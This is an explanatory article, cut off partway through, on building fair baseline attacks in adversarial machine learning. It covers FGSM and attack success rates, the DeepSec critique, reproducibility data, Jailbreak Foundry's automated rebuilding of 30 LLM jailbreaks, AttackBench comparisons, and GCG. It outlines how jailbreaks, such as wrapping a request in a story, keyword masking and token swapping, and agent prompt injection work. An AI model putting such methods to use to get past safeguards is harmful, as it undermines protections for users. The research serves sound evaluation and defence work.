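# Fair baselines for adversarial attacks: re-implementing published attacks and adapting them to other models and datasets

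## What is a baseline attack, and why do researchers rebuild or adapt it?

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a machine-learning model fail. The attacker might alter the model's input, tamper with its training data, or query it repeatedly to extract private information. A defence is a change to the model, or to the system around it, meant to stop such attacks.

Researchers who propose a new attack or defence usually also run an attack that other people published earlier, called the baseline attack. They hope the new attack will beat it or the new defence will stop it. Often the baseline exists only as a description, or as code for another model, so they have to rebuild or modify it first. Their results then depend partly on the attack and partly on how well they did this.

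The best-known attack on an image classifier is also one of the simplest. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked out in which direction a slight change to each pixel of a photograph would increase the error of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, and moved every pixel one tiny step that way. In symbols, the change is

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

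where x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, J the cost that training tries to keep low, and ε the size of the step. They set ε to 0.007, roughly the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can store. As *Adversarial Examples* (2018) recounts, the model first labelled the picture "panda" with 57.7% confidence and afterwards "gibbon" with 99.3%. A person sees no difference. The method goes by the name of fast gradient sign method, or FGSM.

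The same authors tried training on altered images as well as clean ones as a defence. On handwritten digits, this cut the share of FGSM images that one type of network misclassified from 89.4% to 17.9%. This is a real gain against FGSM, but it may not carry over to other attacks. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, warn that FGSM was never intended as a strong test, and that a weak form of this training can spoil the gradient around each image, so that FGSM no longer finds the altered images that would still fool the model.

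For language models, the usual example is the jailbreak, an attempt to get a chatbot to comply with a request it was trained to refuse, for instance by wrapping the request in a story. There is no correct label to check the reply against, so a judge, which can be a person, a rule or another model, has to decide whether it counts as a success. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 30 published jailbreaks and compared them across ten models, with GPT-4o as the judge throughout. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which maps the wider field for the US standards institute NIST, also covers poisoned training data and attacks on privacy, such as working out whether somebody's record was in the training set.

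### What the numbers measure

The model under attack is called the target model, or "victim model" in some papers. A threat model is a description of what the attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. For example, it might allow the attacker to see all of the target model's parameters and change each pixel by up to a small amount. The threat model sets this limit, but adversarial examples don't have to be imperceptible by definition, as *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out.

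The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attempts that meet the stated criterion of success. For images with a size limit ε, Cinà, Rony and colleagues, in *AttackBench*, write it as

ASR(ε) = (1/|D|) · Σ I(dₓ ≤ ε)

where D is the set of test images, dₓ is the size of the successful change that the attack found for image x, and I is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack, is then 1 − ASR(ε). The subtraction works only if images that the model got wrong from the start count as successes for the attacker, and papers differ on this.

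Comparing attacks by success rate can mislead when the rates are computed over different sets of images. *A critique of the DeepSec Platform* (Carlini, 2019) examines a testing platform that reported success rates of 39% for one attack and 16.3% for another against the same defence. The 39% was computed over only the 134 images that had already fooled an undefended model, while the 16.3% was computed over all 1,000. The attack with the lower percentage was in fact the stronger one, with about 163 successes compared with 52.

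The query budget is the number of forward and backward passes through the target model, or calls to it, that an attack may use. A surrogate (or "substitute") model is one that the attacker controls and uses to prepare an attack on another model. This works because an altered image that fools one model often fools others.

An adapted attack is a published attack that somebody has modified to run on a model, dataset or task it wasn't built for. An adaptive attack, by contrast, is designed against one particular defence, using knowledge of how that defence works. An image attack rewritten to accept sound recordings is adapted but not adaptive. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen published defences they examined. They report that defence papers commonly reuse an adaptive attack that beat an earlier defence without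 considering how to change it for the new one. An attack reused this way is no longer adaptive, because it wasn't designed against the new defence.

### Five ways to obtain a baseline

Researchers sometimes rebuild a method because its code isn't available. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten defences, seven of which the researchers implemented themselves because they could find no public code, even after contacting the authors. Some attacks also lack code, and Fang and colleagues had only the text of the paper for 8 of their 30 jailbreaks. In other cases, code exists but doesn't cover everything the researchers need. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) required 15 attacks, and each existing software platform offered fewer than ten of them.

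Whatever the reason, authors have five options.

1. They can run the official code, meaning the implementation that the attack's authors released, unchanged. This fixes the algorithm, the default settings and any undocumented tricks. It leaves open whether those defaults suit the new target, and whether the code was right in the first place. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, note that mistakes in released code are common.
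2. They can modify the official code. The core of the method stays put, and everything they touched is open: image size, preprocessing, the function that the attack optimises. Readers can assess the result only if the authors list the changes.
3. They can use a library's version, which somebody has rewritten to fit a common interface. Data handling and scoring are then the same for every attack. Whether the rewrite behaves like the original is open, and Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, say that library writers frequently skip that check.
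4. They can write a re-implementation, new code based on the paper. This fixes what the paper states and nothing else. Jailbreak papers, for example, sometimes omit how the target generated its replies or how often the attack retried. In return the new code is an independent check on the old, which Pineau and colleagues regard as valuable in its own right.
5. They can quote the published number. This keeps the original authors' own execution, presumably a competent one, and costs nothing. But the target, the data, the query budget and the criterion of success may all differ from those of the new experiment. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) counts more than ten mutually incompatible measures of success in 34 works.

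The options overlap in practice. Fang and colleagues wrote new code for 22 of their jailbreaks, but consulted the official code where the paper was unclear.

### Why the errors are not neutral

Suppose an old attack succeeds 70% of the time on some model when implemented well. Researchers proposing a new attack need the old one as a baseline, but they adapt it carelessly and get only 45%. Their own attack reaches 60%, so they report a gain of 15 points. They really measured every number in their table, but their attack is 10 points worse than a well-implemented version of the old one.

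Suppose researchers make the same mistake when testing a new defence. They run the old attack carelessly, it succeeds 45% of the time, and they report a robust accuracy of 55%. If they had run it well, it would have succeeded 70% of the time, leaving a robust accuracy of 30%. If an earlier, properly tested defence has a robust accuracy of 40%, the new defence appears to be 15 points better when it is actually 10 points worse.

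A weak baseline makes a new attack look better than it is, and a weak attack does the same for a new defence. This can happen without cheating, because researchers who see 45% for the baseline and 60% for their own attack have the result they hoped for and little reason to look for a bug in the baseline. If the bug were in their own attack, they would probably find it within a week. Carlini and colleagues say that when defences are tested, attacks very often fail because of a correctable error in how the tester applied them, and that such errors are hard to catch.

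DeepSec is a real example. It re-implemented many attacks and defences to fit one interface. On handwritten digits, DeepSec reported a 30.4% success rate for FGSM, but Carlini got 66% when he ran his own version on the same model. For JSMA, another early image attack, DeepSec reported 76%, while the implementation in the CleverHans library reached 95%. Chance does not explain the FGSM difference, because sixteen runs of DeepSec's own code averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, which puts 66% almost five standard deviations away. A researcher who borrowed DeepSec's figure could have presented a new attack with a 50% success rate as a large improvement on FGSM.

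Errors in an evaluation can make an attack look stronger or weaker than it is. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) gives an example of each, from tests in which an AI agent with access to software tools reads text containing an attacker's instructions. One faulty scorer checked only which tool the agent called, not what the agent told the tool to do, and produced an ASR of 21.7% where the corrected count was 1.2%. A separate fault discarded most of the planted texts, so only 4 of 43 reached the agent. Researchers testing a defence would very likely investigate the 21.7%, but an attack that never arrived looks to them like one the defence stopped.

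Rebuilding does not always weaken an attack. Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 jailbreaks and measured the reproduction gap, which is the rebuilt attack's success rate (ASR) minus the ASR in the original paper, under matched settings. The average gap was only +0.26 points, with 16 rebuilds above the published figure and 14 below. Individual gaps ranged from −16 to +20 points, and the typical gap, ignoring the sign, was 5.7 points. Their procedure gave an extra round of repair to any attack that fell more than 10 points short, but none to attacks that overshot, so the first drafts may well have been weaker than the final figures suggest. This rule is sensible for researchers who want to rebuild attacks faithfully, but authors promoting a rival attack don't have to follow it.

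Other areas of machine learning have the same problem. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) describe it in metric learning. Researchers compared new methods with old ones while also upgrading other parts of the system, so the effects they reported were misleadingly large.

### Repeating, reproducing, generalising

If a rebuilt attack is weak on a new model, either the code is wrong or the attack works less well there. To find out which, researchers need to distinguish three activities. Repetition means running the same code on the same model and data to check that it gives the same result. Reproduction, as in "reproduction gap", means writing new code and running it under the original settings. Generalisation means testing whether the result holds on models or data that the original paper didn't try.

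The literature has no agreed names for these. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that the organization swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated", so the meaning of a badge depends on whether ACM issued it before or after mid-May 2020. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* uses "repeatability" for authors rerunning their own work.

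| What changes | Plain word | ACM, since 2020 | Pineau and colleagues | Raff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another team runs the authors' code on the same data | repetition | reproduced | reproducible | reproducibility |
| New code, same data | reproduction | replicated | robust | replicability |
| Authors' code, new data | generalisation | no separate term | replicable | adaptability |
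| New code and new data | generalisation | no separate term | generalisable | replicability |

When researchers rebuild a baseline and also move it to a new dataset, they test reproduction and generalisation at once, so a low score is hard to interpret. If the 45% in the invented case came from a new dataset, readers could not tell from the number alone whether the authors had made a mistake or found a limit of the old attack. Running their code on the original model first would help a good deal. There is also little research to draw on. Of the 101 papers on scientific rigour that Raff and colleagues reviewed, 16.8% dealt mainly with what they call reproducibility and 4.0% with adaptability, a neglect they count among the most glaring in the field.

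### Two meanings of "fair"

Even when a baseline has no bugs, people can disagree about whether it is fair, because the word has two meanings. A baseline can be fair in the sense of being faithful, which means it does only what the published paper describes, with the published settings. Fang and colleagues build to this standard, and their checking step rejects any undocumented change that would alter the attack's behaviour. A baseline can also be fair in the sense of being as strong as competent people can reasonably make it. Carlini and colleagues want this for tests of defences. They argue that default settings are not enough and that the tester should think like an attacker who will spend whatever time it takes.

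These standards can lead to opposite conclusions about the same attack. In the invented case, suppose the old attack reaches 55% on the new model when researchers re-implement it correctly and keep its published settings, and that reaching the 70% takes another day of tuning. The new attack, at 60%, then beats the old one as published but loses to it as a determined attacker would use it. Whether the new attack counts as progress depends on whether the claim is a better recipe than the one in the older paper, or a way to break models that the older idea could not have broken.

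## What is lost when an attack is rebuilt without its authors' code?

Researchers who need an old attack often can't start from its authors' code. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, searched for the code behind 744 machine-learning papers published at the four leading computer-security conferences between 2013 and 2022. They found it for 298 papers, or 40%. When they tried to run all 298 releases, 56% did not run at all. Only 20%, covering about 60 of the 744 papers, ran and came within 5% of the result claimed in the paper.

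The team spent at most an hour debugging each release, so a more patient researcher would have got some of the failed ones working. Most of the causes were ordinary, such as outdated software packages, missing files and missing instructions. One release had more than 70 files, no instructions and a commented-out main program. Another, from a paper claiming a performance gain, printed only "DONE!". The 744 papers also include work such as malware detection, so the figures describe the wider field in which attack papers appear, not only attack papers. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) uses the dataset as a benchmark for automated checks on released code.

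Newer counts are no better. *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,009 papers on all kinds of security research from four other conferences. Of these, 28.9% came with code or data, and about a third of those releases ran. Only 3.9% of the 2,009 papers had a release that reproduced the results.

Anyone testing an attack against existing defences has the same trouble getting the defences to run. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, selected 211 papers that proposed a defence for image classifiers and had public code. After a few hours of work on each, they had 46 running. They stress that this doesn't make the other papers wrong, since in many cases they failed to set up the right software environment.

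When the code is missing or broken, the details have to come from the paper, and many papers leave them out. Of the 744 papers in the 2023 study, 267 did not describe their hyperparameters (the settings that researchers choose before training, such as the number of layers), and another 165 described them only in part. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) checked 72 papers on language models in security for nine pitfalls that threaten validity or reproducibility, and found at least one in every paper. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls present.

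Rebuilding from text often works, though. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, studied 255 attempts to implement a machine-learning paper without its authors' code. Olszewski and colleagues report that 62% of these attempts succeeded, compared with their own success rate of 20% for running released code. Having the released code therefore doesn't guarantee success, but we can't conclude that text is a better guide than code, because the two rates come from different papers and different amounts of effort.

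Even working code may not match the paper. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes Sabre, a defence whose authors rewrote about 300 lines of their code after a published attack broke it. Sabre's paper doesn't mention some of these changes, which were the second major alteration since the code's release. Two researchers who downloaded the official code a month apart could have tested different defences under the same name.

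### The argument over withholding attack code

Some authors withhold attack code because others might misuse it. *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026), which presents an attack on models that search program code, gives this reason and invites researchers to contact the first author. *DACE* (2026), a method that trains a language model's defences against an attacker model, releases the defender's training code and a cleaned archive of attack strategies, but not the attacker's weights. Anyone who wants the uncleaned archive has to sign an agreement not to misuse it.

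Authors also have reasons unrelated to misuse, including private data, intellectual property and plans for a start-up. But of the 269 papers in the 2023 study that withheld their data, 243 contained no explanation. Conferences tolerate missing code. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, instructs reviewers in its checklist not to reject a paper just for lacking code unless the code is central to its contribution.

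It is hard to tell how often authors withhold code because they fear misuse. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on language-model agents that attack computer systems. Authors released source code or prompts for 27 of them, and mentioned the danger of misuse in 19 of those 27 papers but in only 12 of the other 27. These counts fit poorly with the idea that withholding is mostly a considered safety decision, because authors who withhold out of fear of misuse should mention the danger more often. The counts don't prove that authors who withheld weren't worried, since those who release may feel more pressure to discuss the risk.

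The case for releasing code and models is that later tests depend on them. Carlini and colleagues, in their 2019 guide to testing defences, point out that an eight-page conference paper can rarely specify everything, and they treat the source code as the definitive description of the method. They also ask authors to release the trained model used in the paper's experiments, because results on a different model can't be compared exactly with the published numbers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which found complete source code for only four of the defences it studied, calls such a release perhaps the most useful way to make a claim testable.

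Those two works are about defences, where releasing code carries little danger. Releasing attack code can help attackers as well as defenders. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) published a set of test attacks on applications built on language models, and argues that defenders gain more from a reproducible baseline than a skilled attacker gains from a ready-made one. Releasing these attacks was less risky because they used techniques that were already public and targeted four synthetic applications, but the authors still withheld the software that runs them.

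An offer to share code on request does not guarantee access to it. In 2025, Olszewski and colleagues encountered a release that required emailing its authors at an address that no longer existed.

### How Jailbreak Foundry rebuilds an attack

Rebuilding many attacks with one procedure, some with the original code and some without, helps show what is lost when the code is missing. Fang and colleagues rebuilt their 30 jailbreaks this way with Jailbreak Foundry, a system that uses language models in place of human programmers and takes about 28 minutes per attack on average.

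1. **Planner.** One model reads the whole paper, appendices included, and the official code if there is any. It writes a plan that lists the attack's steps in order, its prompt templates word for word, and every parameter with its default value.
2. **Coder.** A second model turns the plan into a program that fits the system's shared library, and fixes errors until the program runs.
3. **Auditor.** A third model compares the program with the plan line by line, without running it. If a step is missing, a default differs or the coder has added something that changes the attack's behaviour, the program goes back to the coder. None of the 30 attacks took more than five rounds. When the rounds run out, the program moves on even if the auditor still objects.
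4. **Evaluation under matched settings.** The system runs the attack on the dataset and target model from the paper's main experiment, with the paper's parameters and, where feasible, its judge. The new ASR then gives the reproduction gap.
5. **Repair.** If the rebuilt attack falls more than 10 points short, a longer-running coding agent looks for the cause and patches the program once. The system then repeats the evaluation and keeps the patched version unless its ASR is lower than before.

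The plan is the weak point, because the auditor is instructed to treat it as the standard and not to read the paper. If the planner misunderstood the paper, the audit will confirm the misunderstanding. An experiment on three attacks suggests that this matters. When Fang and colleagues used a different model, Kimi-K2.5, as the planner, the success rate of GTA, a complicated multi-turn attack, fell from 100% to 46%. With no planner, it was 94%. Using Kimi-K2.5 as the coder or the auditor instead lowered the success rate by at most 8.4 points on any of the three attacks.

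### Rebuilds with and without the official code

Three of the 30 gaps that Fang and colleagues report don't equal the difference between the two success rates printed beside them. Recalculating the gaps leaves the average at +0.26 points but raises the average absolute gap from 5.7 to 5.9 points. Two of the 16 results they counted as above the published figure actually match it exactly.

The 22 attacks with official code differ from the 8 without it, but the average does not show this. The figures below are recalculated from the published and rebuilt success rates and the program lengths that Fang and colleagues list.

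| | With official code | From the paper alone |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 22 | 8 |
| Average published ASR | 81.8% | 90.0% |
| Average gap, in points | +2.0 | −4.5 |
| Median gap, in points | +0.5 | −5.1 |
| Average gap where the published ASR was at least 85% | −1.1 (12 attacks) | −5.4 (7 attacks) |
| Average length of the rebuilt program | 491 lines | 335 lines |

The 6.4-point difference between attacks with and without code may not be entirely due to missing code, because the two groups contain different attacks that were not randomly assigned. The attacks without code had higher published success rates, so they had less room to rise and more room to fall. This seems to explain part of the difference, which shrinks to 4.3 points among attacks with a published rate of at least 85%.

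The judges also differ. Three of the eight papers without code used people to decide which replies counted as successes, and Fang and colleagues replaced them with GPT-4o. A stricter judge could lower the ASR of even a perfectly rebuilt attack. But those three attacks fell short by 2.7 points on average, compared with 5.5 for the other five, so the change of judge probably doesn't explain the group's shortfall.

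The programs may be shorter because authors who don't release code tend to have simpler attacks, which should be easier to rebuild. Or the papers may have left out details without the coder being able to tell. With only eight attacks in the group, one or two unusual ones could also change the average substantially.

The code for these eight attacks was unavailable, but a largely automatic process rebuilt them from the text of their papers, and each still succeeded at least 75% of the time. Losing five points hardly matters to someone who wants to misuse a jailbreak, but it can decide which of two attacks looks better in a comparison. Withholding the code for attacks this easy to describe therefore seems to hinder honest comparison more than misuse. This argument is weaker for attacks that are hard to rebuild, and Fang and colleagues warn that a system like theirs lowers the barrier for attackers.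 They also tested only text jailbreaks that need no access to the target model's parameters, so their results provide little evidence about attacks on image classifiers or on training data.

### What the official code adds

Fang and colleagues ran a cleaner test by rebuilding each of five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the official code as well. The rebuilds from the paper alone had an average ASR of 66.5%, about 10 points below the 77.0% reported in the original papers. With the code, the average was 86.3%, about 9 points above the reported figure.

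The gain was very uneven:

- GTA gained 48.6 points.
- SATA-MLM, which hides a keyword and has the target model fill it in, gained 34.8.
- SATA-ELP, a variant of the same attack, gained 10.1.
- EquaCode and ABJ gained about 5 each.

GTA and SATA-MLM account for four fifths of the total, so 20 points is a poor estimate for a typical attack. Fang and colleagues also picked some of the five because those attacks had beaten their published figures by the widest margins, which makes the average look large. But the experiment compares each attack with itself, so it is better evidence that code matters than the contrast between the 22 and the 8.

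The details missing from the papers were mostly small, and seldom included a new idea. The official code set default values, how often the attack retries and the order of its steps. It also contained longer background text for the role that the target model is asked to play, and strict rules for the format of its reply. An author could easily consider these details too uninteresting to publish. An attack with many parts needs most of them, unlike one that consists of a single template. The paper is sometimes enough, as with SATA-ELP, which reached 54.3% when rebuilt from the paper alone, compared with the 48.0% originally reported.

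Having the official code doesn't guarantee a match with the published result either. ISA, an attack that rewords a request in two steps, had official code but still scored 16 points below its published 72%. Its core logic was already right when checked in the repair step. Fang and colleagues suspect the difference comes from settings outside the attack, such as how the system formats messages and how long a reply it permits by default. A researcher who moves a working attack into a shared library can change these settings without changing the attack itself.

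They also had four rebuilt attacks checked by hand against the official code, on eight criteria with a maximum of 16 points. All four passed, with scores from 12 to 16. TrojFill scored 15 but fell 9.5 percentage points short of its published attack success rate (ASR). ReNeLLM scored 13 and exceeded its published ASR by 13.5 percentage points. The rebuilt ReNeLLM fixes the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, while the original draws a new value for each call. The reviewers classed this as a minor discrepancy. A rebuilt attack that looks faithful to a careful reader may therefore produce a noticeably different ASR.

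### How the repair step moves the average

The average gap of +0.26 is partly a result of the repair rule. Six attacks fell far enough short to trigger a repair. The repairs improved five of them and cut the average shortfall of the six from 16.2 points to 7.6, which raised the average across all 30 attacks by about 1.7 points. Without repairs, the average gap would have been about −1.5. The effect may be slightly larger, because the final success rates listed for the six attacks give an average shortfall of 5.7 points, not 7.6.

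A gap of −1.5 would still be a good result. But the system keeps the better of two runs, which can raise the score but never lower it. Success rates vary from run to run, so even a patch that did nothing would sometimes raise the score. The published ASR is also the target of the repair, so a repaired attack's agreement with the paper is no longer independent evidence that the paper was right. Researchers who rebuild an attack for a new model have no published figure for that model, so they can't use a shortfall to detect a problem.

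Four rebuilt attacks, all with official code, beat their published figures by more than 10 points, and the rule left them unchanged. They make the average for the group with code positive; the other 18 attacks in it average −1.1. SATA-MLM exceeded its published figure by the most, 20 points, which Fang and colleagues attribute to more reliable execution, including stronger retries that reduce invalid or refused attempts. Stronger retries change the attack, so the rebuilt version is a stronger baseline but a less faithful one. A new jailbreak that reached 80% in the same test would beat SATA-MLM's published 68% but not the rebuilt version's 88%.

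## How far apart can two implementations of the same attack be?

A rebuilt attack can fail to match its published result for reasons other than its code. A cleaner test of the code is to run several existing implementations of one attack on the same model and data. Cinà and colleagues did this for image classifiers with AttackBench (AAAI 2025).

They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks. The code came from six public libraries (AdvLib, ART, CleverHans, DeepRobust, Foolbox and TorchAttacks) and, where they could get it, from the attack's inventors. They ran all 102 against five models for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and 35 of them against four models for ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. With one main exception, they left each implementation on its default settings, and they capped every attack at 2,000 passes through the model per image. Their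 results therefore roughly describe the code as a researcher would download it.

The figure of 102 counts each piece of code once for every norm it supports. A norm measures the size of a change to an image. The ℓ0 norm counts the altered values, ℓ1 adds the sizes of the changes, ℓ2 is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and ℓ∞ is the largest single change. FGSM, which moves every pixel by the same tiny step, works with ℓ∞.

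### A score for closeness to the best attack

An attack's success rate at a single limit on the size of the change can mislead, because the attack may do well at that limit and badly at a slightly smaller one. Cinà and colleagues therefore plot the model's robust accuracy across all values of the limit, ε. The curve starts at the model's accuracy on clean images and falls as ε grows. A stronger attack makes the curve fall at smaller ε, which leaves less area under it.

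That area also depends on how accurate and how robust the model is, so they compare it with two reference points. One is an attack that never succeeds. Its curve stays flat, and the area under it is a rectangle. The other is an imaginary best attack, put together by taking, for each image, the smallest successful change that any implementation in the benchmark found. The optimality score is

score = (ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*)

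where ρ is the accuracy on clean images, ε₀ the size at which the best attack has fooled the model on every image, A the area under the tested attack's curve and A* the area under the best attack's curve.

Suppose a model classifies 90% of clean images correctly and ε₀ is 10. The rectangle has an area of 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the best attack leaves an area of 3, it removes 6 units of the rectangle. If the tested attack leaves 4.5, it removes 4.5, so its score is 4.5/6, or 0.75. The average score over all the models for a dataset is called global optimality and is usually written as a percentage.

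The best attack here is only the best of those in the benchmark, so an implementation's score can change when somebody adds a stronger attack. Many implementations return the last altered image they produced, even if an earlier one was better. AttackBench keeps the best image from the whole run, so a researcher who uses such an implementation directly may get a weaker attack than its score suggests.

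### Where implementations agree

The scores below are for one CIFAR-10 model trained to resist attacks, and come from the detailed results in the extended version of the AttackBench paper by Cinà and colleagues. PGD (projected gradient descent) repeats a step like FGSM's many times, bringing the change to the image back within the size limit after each step. BIM is very similar. APGD is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and FMN searches directly for the smallest change that fools the model.

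| Attack | Norm | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ℓ∞ | 60.3% (all five libraries that offer it) | 60.3% |
| FMN | ℓ∞ | 98.7% (original, AdvLib, Foolbox) | 98.7% |
| PGD | ℓ∞ | 97.9% (DeepRobust) | 94.6% (Foolbox) |
| FMN | ℓ2 | 96.4% (original, AdvLib) | 48.0% (Foolbox) |
| PGD | ℓ2 | 94.9% (TorchAttacks) | 29.4% (AdvLib) |
| BIM | ℓ2 | 95.3% (Foolbox) | 23.8% (ART) |
| APGD | ℓ1 | 97% (original) | 3% (ART) |

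FGSM is a single formula, and five groups' implementations of it agree to a tenth of a point. Attacks with many steps leave more room for differences. Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all the top-ranked attacks rescale the gradient, so that its raw length doesn't determine how far the image moves. None of the first-place attacks kept a fixed step size. Someone re-implementing an attack from a paper could easily mistake the rescaling or the changing step size for a minor detail.

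A library that does well under one norm may do badly under another. Foolbox's FMN matches the original under ℓ∞ but scores only half as high as the original under ℓ2. AdvLib supplies many of the highest-ranked versions in the benchmark, yet its PGD falls from 95.9% under ℓ∞ to 29.4% under ℓ2. Two of AttackBench's authors, Rony and Ben Ayed, also wrote AdvLib, so AdvLib's generally high rank deserves scrutiny, but the low PGD score suggests that they didn't hide its failures.

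A researcher who checked only success rates would have missed almost all of these differences. With no limit on the size of the change, every version in the table fooled the model on more than 90% of the images. AdvLib's PGD under ℓ2 fooled it on 100%, but it needed much larger changes than the other versions did.

### Three versions of APGD

The original code for APGD under ℓ1 averages 90.9% over the five CIFAR-10 models, while ART's version averages about 26%. Cinà and colleagues inspected the code and traced the gap to the number of restarts. ART's version starts from five random points by default, while the original and AdvLib use one.

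More starting points normally make an attack stronger if there is time to use them. But APGD works within a fixed size limit, so AttackBench runs it repeatedly with different limits to find the smallest one at which it succeeds. The search first doubles or halves the limit, then narrows the range. With five restarts, ART's version uses up its passes before the search reaches the small limits. A researcher who tests at a single limit and lets every restart finish might lose nothing by using ART.

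The restarts are unlikely to explain the whole drop. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model, ART's APGD scores 95.8% under ℓ2 and 93.2% under ℓ∞, but 12% under ℓ1, and the default of five restarts presumably applies to all three. The algorithm itself may differ too. The original code's ℓ1 results are labelled APGD-ℓ1, a later variant designed for that norm, while ART's are labelled APGD. Cinà and colleagues explain that the textbook ℓ1 step changes only one value of the image at a time, which works poorly once pixels have to stay within their valid range, while APGD-ℓ1 changes many values at once. If ART's version lacks this improvement, part of the 65-point gap comes from comparing two different algorithms.

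On ImageNet, the official code did worse. Cinà and colleagues report scores for the original APGD of 36.2% under ℓ2 and 39.1% under ℓ∞, compared with 95.9% and 97% for AdvLib's version. They observed that the two versions use different default loss functions, the quantity an attack tries to increase or decrease. The original uses cross-entropy, which depends on the probability the model assigns to the correct label. AdvLib uses the difference of logits ratio, which takes the difference between the model's raw scores for the correct class and its strongest rival, then divides by the spread among the top scores. When a model is very sure of its answer, the gradient of the cross-entropy can shrink almost to zero, leaving little to guide the attack. The difference of logits ratio is much less sensitive to the model's confidence.

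That makes the loss a plausible cause, but a difference in the code is weaker evidence than running the original with AdvLib's loss. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the original averages 97.5% and AdvLib's version 96.2%, so if the same default losses applied there, they made little difference. The 36.2% for ℓ2 is also doubtful, because it contradicts the paper's list of top attacks on ImageNet, which groups the original and AdvLib's version under ℓ2 as having similar results. The ℓ∞ comparison has no such conflict.

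If the ℓ∞ figures are right, official code can be a poor baseline. A new ImageNet attack that scored 60% would beat the official APGD by about 21 points and lose to AdvLib's version by 37. Its developers could truthfully say they had used the official code with its published defaults, even though a much stronger implementation was available.

On the undefended CIFAR-10 model, the TorchAttacks version of APGD made one forward pass and no backward pass, so it never calculated a gradient. It was credited with success on 5.2% of the images, probably ones the model had already misclassified. When Cinà and colleagues ran it on one image at a time, it scored 98.5%, about the same as the original and AdvLib versions. The main tests used batches of 128 images, so the fault probably lies in how the code handles batches or in how it interacts with the benchmark's software.

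The case also shows a problem with the score. The formula gives 0 to an attack that does nothing, but the published score for this run is 66%. The calculation must treat failed attempts in a way the formula doesn't show. Scores for versions that fail on most images are therefore hard to interpret, which is a reason to read them next to the success rate.

### Wasted passes and crashes

Two programs can implement the same mathematics and still differ in strength when computing time is limited. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack follows the gradient of the difference between two of the model's raw scores. A programmer can subtract the scores and calculate one gradient, or calculate a gradient for each score and subtract those. The result is the same, but the second method needs two backward passes instead of one. Cinà and colleagues found the two-pass method in code for CW and for another attack,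 FAB.

The effect may be visible in ART's CW. It made 476 forward and 1,523 backward passes under ℓ2 against the model in the table above, and fooled the model on 61.2% of images with no limit on the size of the change. The Foolbox, AdvLib and CleverHans versions all exceeded 99%. The wasted passes probably aren't the only cause, because TorchAttacks' CW made equal numbers of forward and backward passes and reached only 72.9%.

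Other faults stop a program altogether:

- The original code for BB, an attack that starts from an image the model already gets wrong and works back towards the correct one, crashes unless it finds such a starting point for every image in the batch.
- TorchAttacks' DeepFool crashes on a batch if any image has a label equal to the number of classes.
- Foolbox's FMN under ℓ0 crashes while adjusting the change to fit its size limit.

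The introduction to the AttackBench paper counts five programming errors. The text describes three crashes and a missing feature. The missing feature is the ability to use a different limit for each image in a batch, which only AdvLib offers for fixed-limit attacks. Crashes damage a comparison less than the default settings in ART do, because researchers don't publish results from a program that stopped halfway.

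### DeepSec's attack code

FGSM is simple enough that five libraries' implementations of it agree, but DeepSec's succeeded less than half as often as Carlini's. DeepSec's success rates for stronger attacks were also low. With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale where 1 is the distance from black to white, it reported 75.6% for BIM and 82.4% for PGD. The earlier work Carlini cites had reported 100% for both. This comparison is less direct than the one for FGSM because the figures come from different papers and perhaps different models.

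Carlini checked four of DeepSec's attacks and found at least one significant flaw in each. Correct, open implementations of all four already existed in CleverHans, but DeepSec's developers hadn't compared their code with them. Carlini says that writing new code without looking at the old is extremely valuable as a check on published results, provided that the programmers compare the two versions afterwards.

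DeepSec reported that an attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.6 succeeds less often than one limited to 0.2. This could have served as a warning, because an attacker with the higher limit can always make the smaller change, and would succeed at least as often if it used that limit well. Carlini attributes the anomaly to the design of the experiment, not to the attack code.

DeepSec's paper also didn't indicate how much its results varied. He found a standard deviation of 6.8 points for its FGSM, so the difference between two runs of the same code would have a standard deviation of 6.8 × √2, or about 9.6 points. The results were roughly normally distributed, so two runs would differ by more than that about a third of the time. A table with one run per attack could easily show two equally strong attacks 10 points apart. The formula for FGSM has no random element, so the variation presumably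 came from elsewhere in the experiment, such as the choice of test images.

### Impossible tokens in attacks on language models

Software for attacking language models has its own sources of error, many of them in the code that passes text to the model. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GCG, a widely used attack, adds a string of tokens to a request and keeps swapping them to make the model more likely to comply. It chooses tokens directly, but someone attacking a chatbot over the internet can usually send only text, which the provider's software then splits into tokens.

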